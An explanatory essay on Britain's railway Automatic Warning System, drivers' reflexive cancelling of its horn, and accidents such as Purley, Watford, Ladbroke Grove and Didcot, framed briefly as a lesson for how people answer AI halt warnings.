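# Reflexive cancellation and isolation of Britain's Automatic Warning System, the Southall crash, and what they suggest about AI halt warnings

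## How the Automatic Warning System worked

The Automatic Warning System (AWS) is British railway safety equipment that sounds a bell in the driver's cab when the signal ahead is green and a horn when the signal is any other colour. If the driver does not press a button within two or three seconds of the horn, the equipment applies the brakes. British Railways, the nationalised operator, adopted it in the 1950s, and trains still carry it. In June 2023, drivers on a fast line at Wood Green in north London were getting two horn warnings from portable magnets that engineers had laid for an emergency speed limit on a neighbouring track, according to *Overspeeding incidents at Wood Green, and Melton Lane level crossing*.

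Pressing the button silences the horn and prevents the automatic braking, but does not slow the train. Railway staff call this cancelling or acknowledging the warning. Over the decades, many drivers came to cancel by habit. In September 1997, a high-speed train passed two warning signals at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The AWS on that train was switched off, so no horn sounded. Discussions of AWS tend to conflate drivers who cancel the horn and carry on, trains that run with the horn disconnected, and drivers who have come to rely on the horn and are left without it.

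Similarly, when an AI system stops partway through a long task, or an overseer stops it, a person may now have to answer a notice before the work continues. It is unclear whether people would answer these halt warnings as unthinkingly as some drivers answered the horn, but the railway has about seventy years of relevant experience.

### Signal colours and stopping distance

The colour-light signals on busy British main lines can show four indications. Green means the line ahead is clear. Double yellow means the next signal is at single yellow, and single yellow means the next one is at red. Red, which the railway calls "danger", means stop.

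Drivers need this much notice because fast trains take so long to stop. A train at 125 mph covers about 56 metres every second. If its brakes slow it by 0.9 metres per second each second, a normal rate for a passenger train braking firmly, it needs about 62 seconds and a little over 1.7 km to stop. No driver can count on seeing a red light from that far away, especially in fog or round a curve, so the cue to brake has to come from signals well before the red one.

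With only one yellow, the yellow signal would have to be a full braking distance before the red. A second yellow lets engineers put signals closer together, so more trains can run, while giving drivers the same notice. The Ministry of Transport (1963) described a line with a 90 mph limit where the signals went from green to double yellow, to yellow, to red. The full stopping distance from 90 mph lay between the double yellow and the red, so a driver at full speed had to start braking at the double yellow or very soon after it.

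Near Southall the two warning signals were roughly a kilometre apart, or about 18 seconds at 125 mph. If a driver at that speed does nothing at the double yellow and starts braking at the single yellow, at the rate assumed above, the train reaches the red signal a further kilometre on at about 80 mph. At full speed, the second warning alone therefore comes too late for the driver to stop at the red.

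A signal passed at danger, or SPAD, occurs when a train passes a red signal without permission. A signaller can authorise a driver to pass a red, for instance when the signal has broken down. The railway counts separately the cases where a signal turns red too late for the train to stop. Most SPADs are short overruns by a driver who braked a little late, and the train usually stops within the stretch of track that signallers keep clear beyond the signal. The serious ones tend to involve a driver who has not noticed that the signal is red. RAIB (2023), Britain's rail accident investigation branch, traced a 2015 SPAD to a driver who had not slowed on the approach and could not stop after realising that the signal was red. At Purley, in south London, a train from Littlehampton passed a red signal in 1989 and hit the back of one from Horsham. Five passengers died and 88 people needed hospital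 treatment (Department of Transport, 1990).

### One warning, step by step

AWS uses a pair of magnets between the rails, normally about 183 metres (200 yards) before the signal. The *AWS and TPWS Handbook* (2015), written for drivers and signallers by RSSB, the rail industry's standards body, allows a longer distance on high-speed lines and a shorter one on slow lines. (TPWS is the later Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes trains that pass certain red signals.) The train passes over a permanent magnet first and an electromagnet just after it. Current flows through the electromagnet only when the signal is green.

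A receiver under the train detects each magnetic field and its polarity. In Britain the permanent magnet presents a south pole and the electromagnet presents a north pole, so at a green signal the receiver detects south and then north. The south pole sets the equipment, the north pole resets it within a second, and a bell, or a chime on newer trains, sounds in the cab. A disc on the driver's desk shows all black, and the driver does not need to do anything.

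At a double yellow, a single yellow or a red, the electromagnet is off, so the receiver detects only a south pole. If no north pole follows within a second, the horn sounds. *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, by McLeod, Walker and Mills, gives the horn's tone as 800 Hz and the bell's as 1,200 Hz, so the two are easy to tell apart. The driver must press and release the button, since holding it down does not cancel the warning. The horn then stops and the disc changes to a pattern of black and yellow spokes, which railway staff call the sunflower. It stays on display until the train reaches the next magnet, reminding the driver that they have acknowledged a warning and are now responsible for controlling the train.

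If the driver does not press the button in time, the emergency brakes come on. RSSB puts the time allowed at two to three seconds, and the usual engineering figure is 2.75 seconds. The driver can then press the button and, after a delay, release the brakes, but RAIB notes that the rules require the driver to stop and contact the signaller after any such intervention.

The table follows one warning at 125 mph, starting when the receiver crosses the permanent magnet. It assumes the magnet is at the normal distance from the signal.

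| Time | Position of the train | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 183 m before the signal | Receiver detects the permanent magnet |
| 1.0 s | about 127 m before | Horn starts |
| 3.3 s | at the signal | Train passes the signal |
| 3.75 s | about 27 m beyond | Brakes apply, if the driver has not cancelled |

At 125 mph, the automatic braking begins at about the signal itself. At a double yellow this is early enough, because the whole stopping distance still lies ahead. At a red it would be too late, because the train would need another mile or more to stop. The horns at the preceding yellows protect a fast train from a red signal, provided that the driver either brakes on hearing them or fails to cancel them. If the driver cancels both and does not brake, the equipment gives no further help. The handbook states that AWS does not relieve the driver of the duty to observe and obey signals.

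### Failing towards a warning

A train passes the permanent magnet first, and that magnet needs no electricity. If a cable breaks or the supply fails, only the electromagnet stops working, so the next train detects a south pole without a north, and the horn sounds. A warning at a green signal is a nuisance and may delay the train slightly, but the driver loses no protection. Engineers call this a right-side failure, meaning a fault that leaves equipment in its safe state. A bell at a yellow or red signal would be a wrong-side failure.

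At a colour-light signal, current reaches the electromagnet only when a relay has confirmed that the green lamp is lit. At an older semaphore signal, which uses an arm on a post, a contact in the circuit closes only when the arm has moved at least 27.5 degrees from caution.

Some false warnings result from the track layout, without any fault. On a single-track line, a train going the other way crosses the electromagnet first and the permanent magnet second, so it gets a horn meant for trains in the opposite direction. Engineers can fit a suppressor, a coil that diverts the permanent magnet's field while current flows through it. If the coil loses power, the horn comes back, which is again the safe way to fail. A cheaper remedy is a lineside sign after the magnet to show the driver that the warning does not apply.

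If the permanent magnet is missing or the receiver under the cab has failed, the system cannot warn the driver, who hears neither bell nor horn. McLeod and colleagues include a missing magnet among twenty situations that they thought could mislead a driver, because the driver expects a warning, gets none and brakes late. An alert driver may notice the silence, but the system does not apply the brakes. The system also stays silent and does not brake if someone has operated the isolation switch, which takes the equipment out of use.

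### From the Great Western to British Railways

The idea of a warning in the cab is older than colour-light signals. On lines with semaphores, a separate "distant" signal gave drivers advance notice. It showed clear if the stop signals beyond it were clear, and caution if they were not. Missing a distant signal in fog had long been a deadly danger. In 1906 the Great Western Railway began trials of a device that repeated the distant signal in the cab. A shoe under the engine rubbed along a metal ramp between the rails. At clear, current in the ramp rang a bell. At caution, the ramp carried no current and a siren sounded. From about 1910 the brakes also came on automatically with the siren. The driver cancelled the warning with a lever. A flat trackside battery also set off the siren, so this system too failed towards a warning.

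The Great Western put the device on all its main lines. It had drawbacks elsewhere, because snow and wear troubled systems that relied on physical contact, and the heavy currents on electrified lines could interfere with the equipment. The inventor Alfred Hudd removed the need for contact by using a permanent magnet and an electromagnet, one after the other. Several railways tried his system in the 1930s, and by 1947 it was on the line from London to Tilbury and Southend, but most of the network had no warning system.

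On 8 October 1952 an express from Perth ran through two signals at danger and hit a standing local train at Harrow and Wealdstone, north-west of London. A second express then ran into the wreckage. The crash killed 112 people, according to Hansard (1953), the record of debates in Parliament. Less than three weeks later the Minister of Transport, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told the Commons that no form of automatic train control, as people then called such equipment, was in use on the main line between Euston and Rugby, which runs through Harrow (Hansard, 1952). The Ministry of Transport's *Report on the Double Collision which occurred on 8th October, 1952* (1953) discussed the subject. In July 1953 the minister promised to act as soon as trials succeeded and the chief inspecting officer was satisfied that the equipment was reliable (Hansard, 1953). By November the British Transport Commission, which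 ran the railways, had decided to extend automatic train control, according to a ministerial answer (Hansard, 1953).

British Railways developed a version that combined the Great Western's bell and horn with Hudd's magnets and added the visual reminder in the cab. The Ministry approved it in November 1956. In December 1957, on a line without the equipment near Lewisham in south-east London, a steam-hauled train passed two yellow signals and a red in fog and ran into a stationary train. Ninety people died, and pressure to finish installing the equipment grew. The name Automatic Warning System came into use in 1959, and by the middle of that year the equipment was working between King's Cross and York, Euston and Rugby, and Edinburgh and Glasgow.

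Harrow and Lewisham were both crashes in which a driver seemed to have missed the signals, and a loud horn backed by a brake is a sensible response. It guards against a driver fainting, dozing off or losing sight of the signals in fog. It also assumes that any other driver will heed the signal. McLeod and colleagues quote the railway writer Adrian Vaughan, who said the designers of the Hudd system had "utterly taken for granted" that a driver would do so.

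The hardware supports Vaughan's account. On the Great Western engines, the siren reset when the lever sprang back to its normal position, so a driver could not defeat the system by jamming the lever down. The AWS button likewise has to come back up before the press counts. The engineers guarded against tampering but made no provision for a driver who operated the device correctly, within the time allowed, and then kept going at full speed.

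## Cancelling a warning without acting on it

The AWS equipment can detect only whether the driver presses and releases the button in time. When the driver does, the horn stops and the train can continue, whether the driver has read the signal and worked out where to brake or is thinking about something else. Writers on railway safety therefore tend to treat any crash that followed a cancelled horn as a case of thoughtless button-pressing. Some of those crashes probably were, but to know which, an investigator has to find out what the driver had noticed, and that has usually been the hardest thing to establish.

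### What counts as reflexive cancellation

Reflexive cancellation means cancelling the horn by habit, without taking in what it warns of. The habit alone is harmless, since experienced drivers do most of their work by habit and do it well. The problem is failing to take in the warning.

A driver who cancels a warning absent-mindedly, then looks up and sees a yellow light, will brake as usual, and nobody will hear of the lapse. The reflex removes one safeguard, but the train is in danger only if the driver also misses the signal.

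People in the industry saw the risk long ago. In *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, a companion to their study of AWS, McLeod, Walker and colleagues quote a writer named Allen on lines where trains run close together and drivers meet one yellow signal after another. Drivers have to cancel a horn at each signal, and Allen thought there was a real risk of the press "degenerating into a reflex action". McLeod, Walker and colleagues add, from research on watch-keeping, the job of waiting for rare events, that frequent signals that need no response may make people's attention fade faster.

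Three other kinds of press look much the same from outside, and none of them involves a lapse of attention.

Often the driver has seen the signal before the horn sounds. British Rail required signals to be visible for at least seven seconds at the line's top speed. According to the Department of Transport's *Report on the Collision that occurred on 4th March 1989 at Purley* (1989), that came to 283.5 metres on a 90 mph line. At 90 mph the horn starts about 143 metres before the signal, which has by then been in view for about three and a half seconds. A driver who has been looking ahead knows that the signal is yellow and expects the horn, so the press is fast and practised, and the driver's hand may already be on the button.

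A driver may also hear the horn, understand it as a warning and cancel it, but be wrong about what lies ahead, perhaps mistaking a single yellow signal for a double yellow. Researchers who study human error call this a mode error, meaning a correct response to the wrong situation. Measures to keep drivers alert do little to prevent this error, because the driver was already alert.

In the industry's incident records for 1996 to 2002, the most common cause of signals passed at danger (SPADs) was a driver not responding to a caution signal. McLeod and colleagues describe these drivers as cancelling the warning correctly and then misinterpreting the circumstances. That may well be right for many of them, but a reflexive press would produce the same record, a cancelled horn and no braking, so their description depends on a theory about drivers as well as on the records.

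Finally, there may be nothing for the driver to do. The train may already be moving slowly enough for the signal ahead, or the horn may be for a speed limit that the train is well under. In one of the twenty situations that McLeod and colleagues analysed, trains bunch up behind an emergency speed limit, and the drivers cancel one horn after another at low speed, rightly doing nothing further.

The bad habit probably also comes from these justified presses. "No action needed" was among the four most common factors across the twenty situations. One suggestion was to set some emergency limits at a different speed from the one drivers normally keep under a single yellow, so that the horn would sometimes require a real change and break the routine.

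A good driver does not brake as soon as the horn sounds, even when braking is necessary. The Southern Region's chief traction inspector, who was responsible for driving standards there, described the normal technique to the Purley investigation. On seeing a double yellow at the signal before Stoats Nest Junction, a driver would cancel the horn and carry on, then start braking about 200 yards beyond the signal, with the next one in view. At 80 mph, the driver would brake about nine seconds after the horn, and until then the train would move the same way whether or not the driver was paying attention.

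### What drivers reported

The best evidence on how common the reflex is comes from drivers themselves. In a study for RSSB, McLeod and colleagues investigated whether using AWS for more purposes had made drivers less reliable. They ran focus groups, rode in cabs, examined incident reports and sent out a questionnaire, in which 277 drivers took part. One question asked whether the driver had ever cancelled AWS automatically.

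Of the 277 drivers, 155 (56%) reported automatic cancelling. Of these, 77% said it had happened a few times, which the questionnaire defined as one to six, and 3% said once. Another 10% said it happened monthly, 8% weekly and 3% daily. The daily group was about five people, or 2% of everyone surveyed. About a fifth of the 155 said it happened at least once a month, which is roughly one driver in nine overall.

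Around a fifth of the reasons drivers gave concerned extended AWS, the use of the horn for things other than signals, such as temporary speed limits. Drivers also mentioned personal factors, the large number of warnings, and signalling that kept them running on yellows for long stretches, which is the situation Allen had described.

The answers show that more than half of drivers have cancelled a warning automatically, so the experience is not limited to a few who later crashed. They are a poor guide to how often it happens. If a driver hears twenty horns a shift and works 200 shifts a year, that makes 4,000 presses, and six automatic presses a year would be about one in 670. The true figure should be higher, because drivers can report only the presses they later realised were automatic, and the most reflexive ones leave no memory.

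The question's wording could, however, have inflated the figure, because a driver might reasonably say "automatically" of a quick press made after reading the signal. Some of the 155 may have meant this. But the reasons they gave, such as the number of warnings or a long run of yellows, suggest that many were describing something that felt like a fault. The question did not ask what drivers had seen before pressing, so the 56% probably includes both kinds of press.

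### What the data recorder logged

Many trains carry a data recorder, which logs the speed, the brakes, the horn and the driver's use of the button. McLeod and colleagues obtained a small sample of this data, in which the horn sounded eleven times. They described the sample as a snapshot of a specific day, driver, driving style and route.

On seven of the eleven, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn began. The paper suggests that the driver had seen the magnet between the rails and pressed in anticipation. On the other four, the driver answered the horn in an average of 0.60 seconds (range 0.49 to 0.89), about a quarter of the time the equipment allows. The paper concludes that the response was highly learnt, anticipatory, or both.

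The seven early presses could equally have come from thought or from habit. A magnet looks the same whether the signal beyond it is green or red, so a driver who presses at the magnet has either read the signal and knows that a horn is coming, or presses at magnets whatever the signal shows. The chart in the paper also records one press after a bell, which needs no response. This slightly favours habit, but it is only one press, and the paper does not discuss it.

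Speed of response doesn't show whether a driver was paying attention, either. A driver who had watched the signal turn yellow would cancel the horn quickly, but so would one who was daydreaming and had pressed the same button thousands of times. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know where the driver was looking. The companion paper reports that Merat and others tracked drivers' eyes on the approach to signals. At a significant proportion of signals, drivers were looking elsewhere until the horn drew their attention, although witnesses at the Southall inquiry had maintained that drivers would always be looking at a signal before the AWS sounded. So drivers do sometimes press the button quickly before reading the signal, though in those cases the horn had made them look, as its designers intended.

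After cancelling, the driver braked on three of the eleven occasions and accelerated on five. McLeod and colleagues judged accelerating after a warning to be mostly "entirely appropriate and legitimate". The signals ahead may have improved since the train slowed for a yellow, or the horn may be for a speed limit higher than the train's current speed.

*Railway Accident at Watford* (1998), by the Health & Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator that then included Britain's railway inspectorate, gives a clear example. A driver bringing an empty train towards Watford Junction cancelled a horn at 53 mph and then accelerated to 66 mph. The signal was a flashing yellow, which meant the points ahead were set for the train to cross to another line, and the driver knew the limit over those points was 50 mph. The driver had plenty of room to speed up and then slow down again, and the inspectors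 called this perfectly correct and in accordance with the Rule Book. About a minute later the empty train hit a passenger train that should not have been there, whose driver had also passed warning signals.

With only eleven horns, seven early presses would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 35% to 85%, even if the horns were independent events. They were not, because they all came from one driver on one route, so the uncertainty about drivers in general is wider still. The average of 0.60 seconds rests on four presses. The driver had not begun braking before any of the eleven horns, although drivers who see a yellow signal in good time should do so fairly often, and the researchers could not explain this. The data show that anticipatory presses happen and that acceleration after a horn can be good driving, but nobody could use them to estimate how many British drivers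 cancelled without thinking.

### Purley, 1989

The Purley accident is the one people most often cite as reflexive cancellation, and it is also the one with no recorder. On 4 March 1989 the train from Littlehampton was travelling at about 80 mph. It passed a double yellow, then a single yellow about a kilometre further on, before a red at the end of the station platform came into view 293 metres ahead. A train of that type needed about 990 metres to stop from 80 mph. British Rail's engineer calculated that if the driver had braked as soon as the red came into view, the train would still have been doing 55 mph at the junction, where the other train was crossing at about 25 mph.

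The driver had 22 years' experience and had never passed a red signal without authority. He had just come back from his annual holiday. He told the Department of Transport's inspecting officer that he remembered a green signal a few miles before Purley but not the next two signals. Then he saw the red and made an emergency brake application. He said "it ran through my mind it should not be that colour". He believed he had not cancelled the AWS.

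The inspecting officer concluded by elimination that the driver must have cancelled the warning twice. Tests on the signals lasted 26 hours, took more than 400 man-hours and found no fault that could have produced a wrong colour. Another driver had seen the proper sequence of double yellow, yellow and red half an hour earlier. Engineers recovered the AWS equipment from the wrecked cab and found it working, apart from slight delays in the bell and in the automatic brake. Working equipment would have braked the train at either yellow signal unless the driver cancelled the horn there, and the guard was sure he would have noticed any earlier braking in the last few miles.

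The reasoning about the presses is strong, but the case about the driver's attention is weaker and depends mainly on his blank memory. The inspecting officer thought he was an experienced and responsible man who had an uncharacteristic lapse in concentration, and that during such lapses drivers like him fail to recognise caution signals but still reset the AWS. This is close to the definition of reflexive cancellation. It also resembles what road-safety researchers call driving without attention, a state in which motorists respond automatically and which the researchers associate with monotonous, uneventful journeys.

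There are reasons to be cautious about the driver's evidence, though. His cab had gone down an embankment and witnesses found him mumbling on the ground, so the gap in his memory could be partly an effect of the crash. He gave his evidence in private, with lawyers advising him, under a limited immunity from prosecution. The Crown still prosecuted him, and he pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 1990. He was sentenced to 18 months, 12 of them suspended, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2007.

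Drivers had passed the signal at red four times before, and two of them came closer to describing the reflex first-hand than the 1989 driver could. In 1984 the driver of a Gatwick Express ran under a series of double yellows, cancelling the warning each time. He did not register that the last signal was a single yellow, and stopped about a coach length past the red. He told the inquiry that repeatedly resetting the AWS under double yellows became "an almost automatic reaction". In April 1986 another driver met a run of single yellows, each of which changed to double yellow as he approached. The last one stayed at single yellow, but he cancelled the warning as before and let the train run on. He then suddenly realised what he had done, and went two or three coach lengths past the red. Managers disciplined both men.

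Neither case was purely a misreading or purely a reflex. The 1984 driver knew he was passing a yellow but mistook which kind, a mode error that a habit of cancelling had made easier. The 1986 driver had learned from the previous signals that a yellow would clear, so he had a reason, though a bad one, for letting the train run. In practice, misreading and reflex reinforce each other, because a driver who expects the next horn to mean nothing new has little cause to look for anything new.

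The inspecting officer thought it unlikely that the 1989 driver had also been expecting the red to clear, because trains often had to stop at that signal and the driver would have known it. Drivers could see the single yellow from more than 1,000 metres back but the red only from about 300. To explain the signal's record, the officer tentatively suggested that a driver might relax while looking at a distant yellow and then be surprised by the red. If so, the 1989 driver had seen the yellow but failed to act on it in time, more because his concentration lapsed over a long approach than because his hand moved by itself. The officer could not choose between these possibilities on the evidence, and said only that AWS could be reset "unheeded by a driver whose concentration has lapsed".

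### Watford Junction, 1996

On 8 August 1996 the 17.04 from Euston to Milton Keynes passed a red signal south of Watford Junction and stopped 203 metres beyond it, in the path of an empty train. The collision killed one passenger and injured 69 people. *Report into the railway accident at Watford South Junction*, a summary from the rail regulator, ORR, describes it as the first train collision to kill a passenger since October 1994. There should have been a recording of the accident.

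The passenger train had recorders in its leading and trailing cabs. Only the leading cab's recorder logs the horn and the driver's use of the button, and it had stopped at 07.08 that morning, hours before the crash, because the device that fed it intermittently lost contact. The trailing cab's recorder kept working and preserved the train's speed and braking, but investigators had no direct record of how the driver responded to the warnings.

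The signaller had put the signal to red at 17.20, when the train was more than three miles away, so no signal changed colour in front of the driver. The train passed the double yellow at about 74 mph while slowing for a 60 mph limit at Bushey station, and ran through the station at 60 mph. It then accelerated, passing the single yellow at about 64 mph under full power and reaching 68 mph. The driver shut off power and braked fully 416 metres before the red signal, but the train took 613 metres to stop. If the driver had braked about seven seconds sooner, the train would have stopped at the signal.

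The Health & Safety Executive had only indirect evidence that the driver cancelled the horns. Its inspectors found the isolation switch in the normal position, so the AWS was in use. The indicator in the damaged cab showed the sunflower, the sign of a cancelled horn, although the Executive warned that the impact might have moved it. The magnets were strong enough to trigger the system, and the same equipment had worked properly earlier in the day, when the other cab was leading. Since the train passed both yellow signals without an automatic stop, the driver almost certainly cancelled both horns.

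The recorder data do not establish what the driver understood by the two warnings. The driver slowed to 60 mph after the train reached the first warning, then speeded up again. A driver who thought the first horn concerned the speed limit at Bushey would do this, but so would one who had cancelled both horns without thought and was keeping to the limits of a familiar route. The writer Stanley Hall, whom McLeod and colleagues quote, found it almost inconceivable that a driver could acknowledge two warnings and do nothing about the red signal, "yet it happens", but his description leaves out these changes in speed.

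The companion paper argues that models of how people process information can be useful for designing equipment but offer very little on why a particular person behaved as they did on a particular day, in particular circumstances. It argues that an investigator has to reconstruct the situation at that moment, including what the driver had just passed and what the driver expected next. At Watford, the recorder that would have supplied some of this information had failed. A jury acquitted the driver of manslaughter in March 1998.

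### Ladbroke Grove, 1999

On the morning of 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains local service left Paddington, passed signal SN109 at red, and hit a high-speed train from Cheltenham almost head-on at Ladbroke Grove, two miles west of the station. Their combined speed was about 130 mph. The collision killed 31 people, including both drivers, so the driver who passed the signal could not be questioned, but the recorder had worked. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry.

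The surviving data recorded both the horns and the driver's presses of the cancel button, so his cancellations don't have to be inferred, unlike those at Purley and Watford. The horn sounded at the single yellow before SN109, and he cancelled it. He then accelerated, when a driver who had understood the yellow would have been preparing to stop. The horn sounded again for SN109, he cancelled it again, and the train passed the red at about 40 mph.

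Cullen's inquiry concluded that the driver probably believed signal SN109 was showing a colour that allowed him to proceed, although he had acknowledged two warnings promptly and applied power between them, as if by reflex. The signal was badly placed. Equipment over the tracks hid parts of it on the approach, its red lamp was off to one side of the others in an unusual arrangement, and bright sunlight was shining on it from low in the sky behind the train. Drivers had passed it at red eight times in the previous six years. This driver had qualified only about two weeks before, after training that the inquiry criticised.

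On that finding, the driver cancelled the warnings correctly and then misread the signal. The horn is the same for yellow and red, so if he thought SN109 was yellow, it would have given him no reason to doubt that or to hesitate before cancelling. His inexperience is also evidence against a reflexive cancellation, because the reflex takes a lot of repetition to form, though a new driver will already have cancelled many horns in training.

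The finding is a judgement of probability about a driver who had died. The recorder data do not rule out that he pressed the button by rote both times and never connected the horn with the signals. But the inquiry had good independent evidence, from the eight earlier drivers and from the layout, that SN109 was hard to read, and no comparable evidence that this driver was inattentive. Misreading is therefore the better explanation, which makes Ladbroke Grove a weak example of reflexive cancellation, even though it has the best record of the button presses.

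### Didcot, 2007

The accident record contains one case in which investigators named unchecked cancelling as part of the cause. In August 2007 a train passed a red signal near Didcot, west of London, after its driver had passed a yellow without responding properly to it. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2008) traced the event to the driver's actions on the approach to the yellow. It thought the most likely explanation was that several things happened together. The driver expected the yellow to change to a less restrictive signal, misunderstood his situation, lost focus on driving, did not register the signal's colour, and cancelled two AWS warnings in quick succession without checking the signal.

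That last element closely matches the definition, since the driver pressed the button once or twice without looking at what the warning was for. The driver also expected the yellow to clear, which recalls the Purley driver of 1986, whose earlier yellows had all improved as he reached them. Even here, the investigators did not treat the presses as sufficient on their own. A driver who cancelled both horns without thinking but then glanced at the signal would have seen a yellow and had the whole distance to the red in which to stop.

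## Why the horn told drivers so little

The Didcot driver probably pressed the button twice without checking the signal, and the horn could not have made up for that. A driver who hears the horn at a signal learns only that the signal is not green, and has to look at the signal or remember it to know whether to ease off, brake firmly or stop.

This mattered less on semaphore lines. There the horn sounded for a distant signal at caution, which told the driver to be ready to stop further on. McLeod and colleagues point out that AWS was meant for semaphores, and that the railway only later used it widely with colour lights. Colour lights split the old caution into several instructions, but the cab equipment still made the same two sounds.

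### One sound for three signals

A double yellow, a single yellow and a red call for different responses, but for all three the driver hears the same horn, presses the same button and sees the same sunflower display. A driver who mistakes a single yellow for a double yellow loses a whole section of track for braking.

The horn can therefore expose only one kind of misreading, when a driver mistakes a yellow or red signal for a green one. Even then, the driver may not believe it. In one of the twenty situations that McLeod and colleagues analysed, the driver looks at a signal for another line, hears a horn that does not match it, and assumes that a fault set off the horn.

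That guess is reasonable, because AWS gives a warning when it fails, so the horn sometimes sounds at a green signal. Designers in other industries make the same trade-off. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how they set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, so that most alarms are false and operators trust them less. McLeod and colleagues report in their companion paper that many of the 277 drivers in the AWS survey gave answers suggesting they knew they could not always trust a warning.

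Accurate horns can also become less effective as warnings. The public inquiry into the Southall crash heard that some suburban drivers rarely met a green signal and cancelled warnings for most of a shift. Those drivers heard the horn much more often than the bell.

### Horns for things other than signals

Extended AWS gave the horn more meanings. The railway put magnets before permanent, temporary and emergency speed limits, and before certain level crossings. There was a good case for each, since a train that takes a curve too fast can derail, and a driver can miss a lineside board as easily as a signal. But all of these magnets trigger the same horn, and drivers can tell the warnings apart only by knowing the route.

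More than three-quarters of the surveyed drivers had met an unexpected magnet, and temporary speed limits accounted for 18% of these. Some 16% of drivers, or about 44 people, had been confused about what a warning meant. Of the places they named, 34% involved extended AWS and the rest had ordinary signal magnets. Without knowing how many horns of each type drivers hear, it is hard to say whether extended AWS is more confusing.

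McLeod and colleagues asked drivers what made AWS riskier, and the top three factors were emergency, temporary and permanent speed limits. Yet the same drivers thought the network would be less safe if the horn sounded only for signals. Both can be true, because a warning at a curve can prevent a derailment and also make the next signal easier to misjudge.

McLeod and colleagues concluded that extended AWS had clearly increased the risk of driver error. They based this on drivers' reports and reasoning about how the warnings work, not on a comparison of SPAD rates before and after the extra magnets arrived. Quantifying the risk was not part of their brief. An increase is plausible, but it could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

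### What the sunflower left out

The sunflower display was supposed to help drivers remember, but it shows only whether the last warning was a horn or a bell. If a driver cancels one horn for a signal and another for a speed limit, the display looks the same as it would after either alone. It may refer to something a few seconds ahead or, according to McLeod and colleagues, many minutes ahead. In one of the twenty situations, a train leaves a line fitted with AWS while the sunflower is showing, and the display stays on long after it has stopped being useful because there are no more magnets to change it.

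In focus groups for an earlier study of driver error, 77.1% of drivers had at least occasionally forgotten the signal's colour after acknowledging the horn, according to *Literature review on cognitive impacts of cab warning systems* by Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues. The review also cites evidence that people may become unsure what an alert refers to after about seven seconds, but that figure comes from a 1983 study of fighter controllers for the Ministry of Defence and is only a rough guide to train driving. At 125 mph a train covers about 390 metres in seven seconds, well short of the distance between the two warning signals near Southall.

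The same magnet can also mean different things from week to week. In another of the situations, a magnet goes with a board that warns of floodwater. The board goes missing, and drivers learn to treat the horn there as a fault. Later the railway uses the magnet for a temporary speed limit, and a driver who still thinks it is faulty has no reason to slow down.

### How an alert driver gets it wrong

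In automation research, a mode is a state of a machine or situation that changes what a signal or control means. Caps Lock, for example, changes what a letter key types. A mode error happens when someone loses track of the current state. McLeod and colleagues quote the researcher David Woods, who thought that people can follow such changes in theory but will occasionally misread the situation when a mistake has consequences. The AWS equipment has hardly any modes. The changing state is mostly outside the cab, in the signals and speed limits ahead, and the driver has to remember it.

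McLeod and colleagues wrote the twenty situations, mostly from discussions with drivers, and laid each one out on a timeline. At each point they marked which of eighteen factors, such as time pressure or distraction, probably applied. They assumed that any factor present while a warning was active made a mode error more likely, and that the likelihood rose with the number of factors.

In the first of the twenty, the speed limit rises in steps to 90 mph and then drops. The railway has put a magnet before the drop, close to a signal. Trains on this route accelerate slowly and are only doing about 60 mph when they get there, so drivers never need to brake for the drop. They hear the horn, press the button and correctly carry on.

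On the day in question, the signal just before that magnet is at caution, which is unusual. The driver hears a horn for the signal and cancels it, then soon hears the usual horn for the speed limit and cancels that too. The sunflower now stands for both the caution signal, which matters, and the speed limit, which never does. The next signal is red. If the driver takes the sunflower to mean the speed limit, the train keeps going at 60 mph until the red comes into view, which may be too late.

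McLeod and colleagues counted six factors at work in that stretch. Across all twenty situations they made 112 such marks, or between five and six for each, so this one is about average. Four factors came up most often:

| Factor | Situations, out of 20 | How it appears in the 90 mph example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations about the route | 14 | The signal is normally clear |
| Uncertainty about what a warning refers to | 14 | Two horns come close together |
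| Ambiguous reference | 13 | One sunflower stands for two warnings |
| No action needed | 13 | The usual horn never calls for braking |

A driver in this situation may be wide awake. Each press is correct, and on every previous trip the horn has meant a pointless speed limit. McLeod and colleagues propose, among other remedies, lowering the 90 mph limit to a speed trains can reach, which would remove the drop in the limit and its magnet. The other horn on this line would then be easier to understand.

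The counts describe the scenarios, not how often real errors occur. McLeod and colleagues chose both the situations and the factors, and treated every factor as equally important. They also said that no magnet is dangerous in itself, because the risk depends on what the driver has just passed and what the driver expects next.

### What a hundred horns teach

Even a driver who never confuses one horn with another learns from experience how often a horn requires action. Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver hears 100 horns at signals. Seventy require no braking beyond what the driver is already doing, 25 require gentle braking, and five require a stop at the next signal. Suppose the railway then adds 25 horns for speed limits on the same route, and the train is already under most of those limits.

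| What the horn calls for | Signal horns | Speed-limit horns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further braking | 70 | 20 | 90 (72%) |
| Gentle braking | 25 | 5 | 30 (24%) |
| Stopping at the next signal | 5 | 0 | 5 (4%) |

Before the change, a driver who cancels the horn and carries on is right 70% of the time. If stops came at random, the driver would have a 60% chance of hearing ten horns in a row without needing to stop. On these figures, drivers would be correct to learn that a horn usually means little.

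The extra horns only slightly reduce the share of horns that call for a stop, from 5% to 4%. If the real figures were similar, extended AWS would have done more harm by making horns ambiguous than by making them more common.

An alarm's positive predictive value is the share of its warnings that are true. It depends on the equipment and on the base rate, which is how often the dangerous event happens. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a simulated chemical plant whose alarm caught 80% of faulty containers but also went off for 40% of good ones. With 53 faulty containers in every 1,000, the alarm goes off correctly about 42 times and wrongly about 379 times, so one alarm in ten is true. With 818 faulty containers in every 1,000, nine in ten warnings from the same alarm are true. A safer railway has fewer trains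 held at red signals, which makes each horn less likely to matter.

People adjust to these proportions. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true. The other 10% answered all of them or none.

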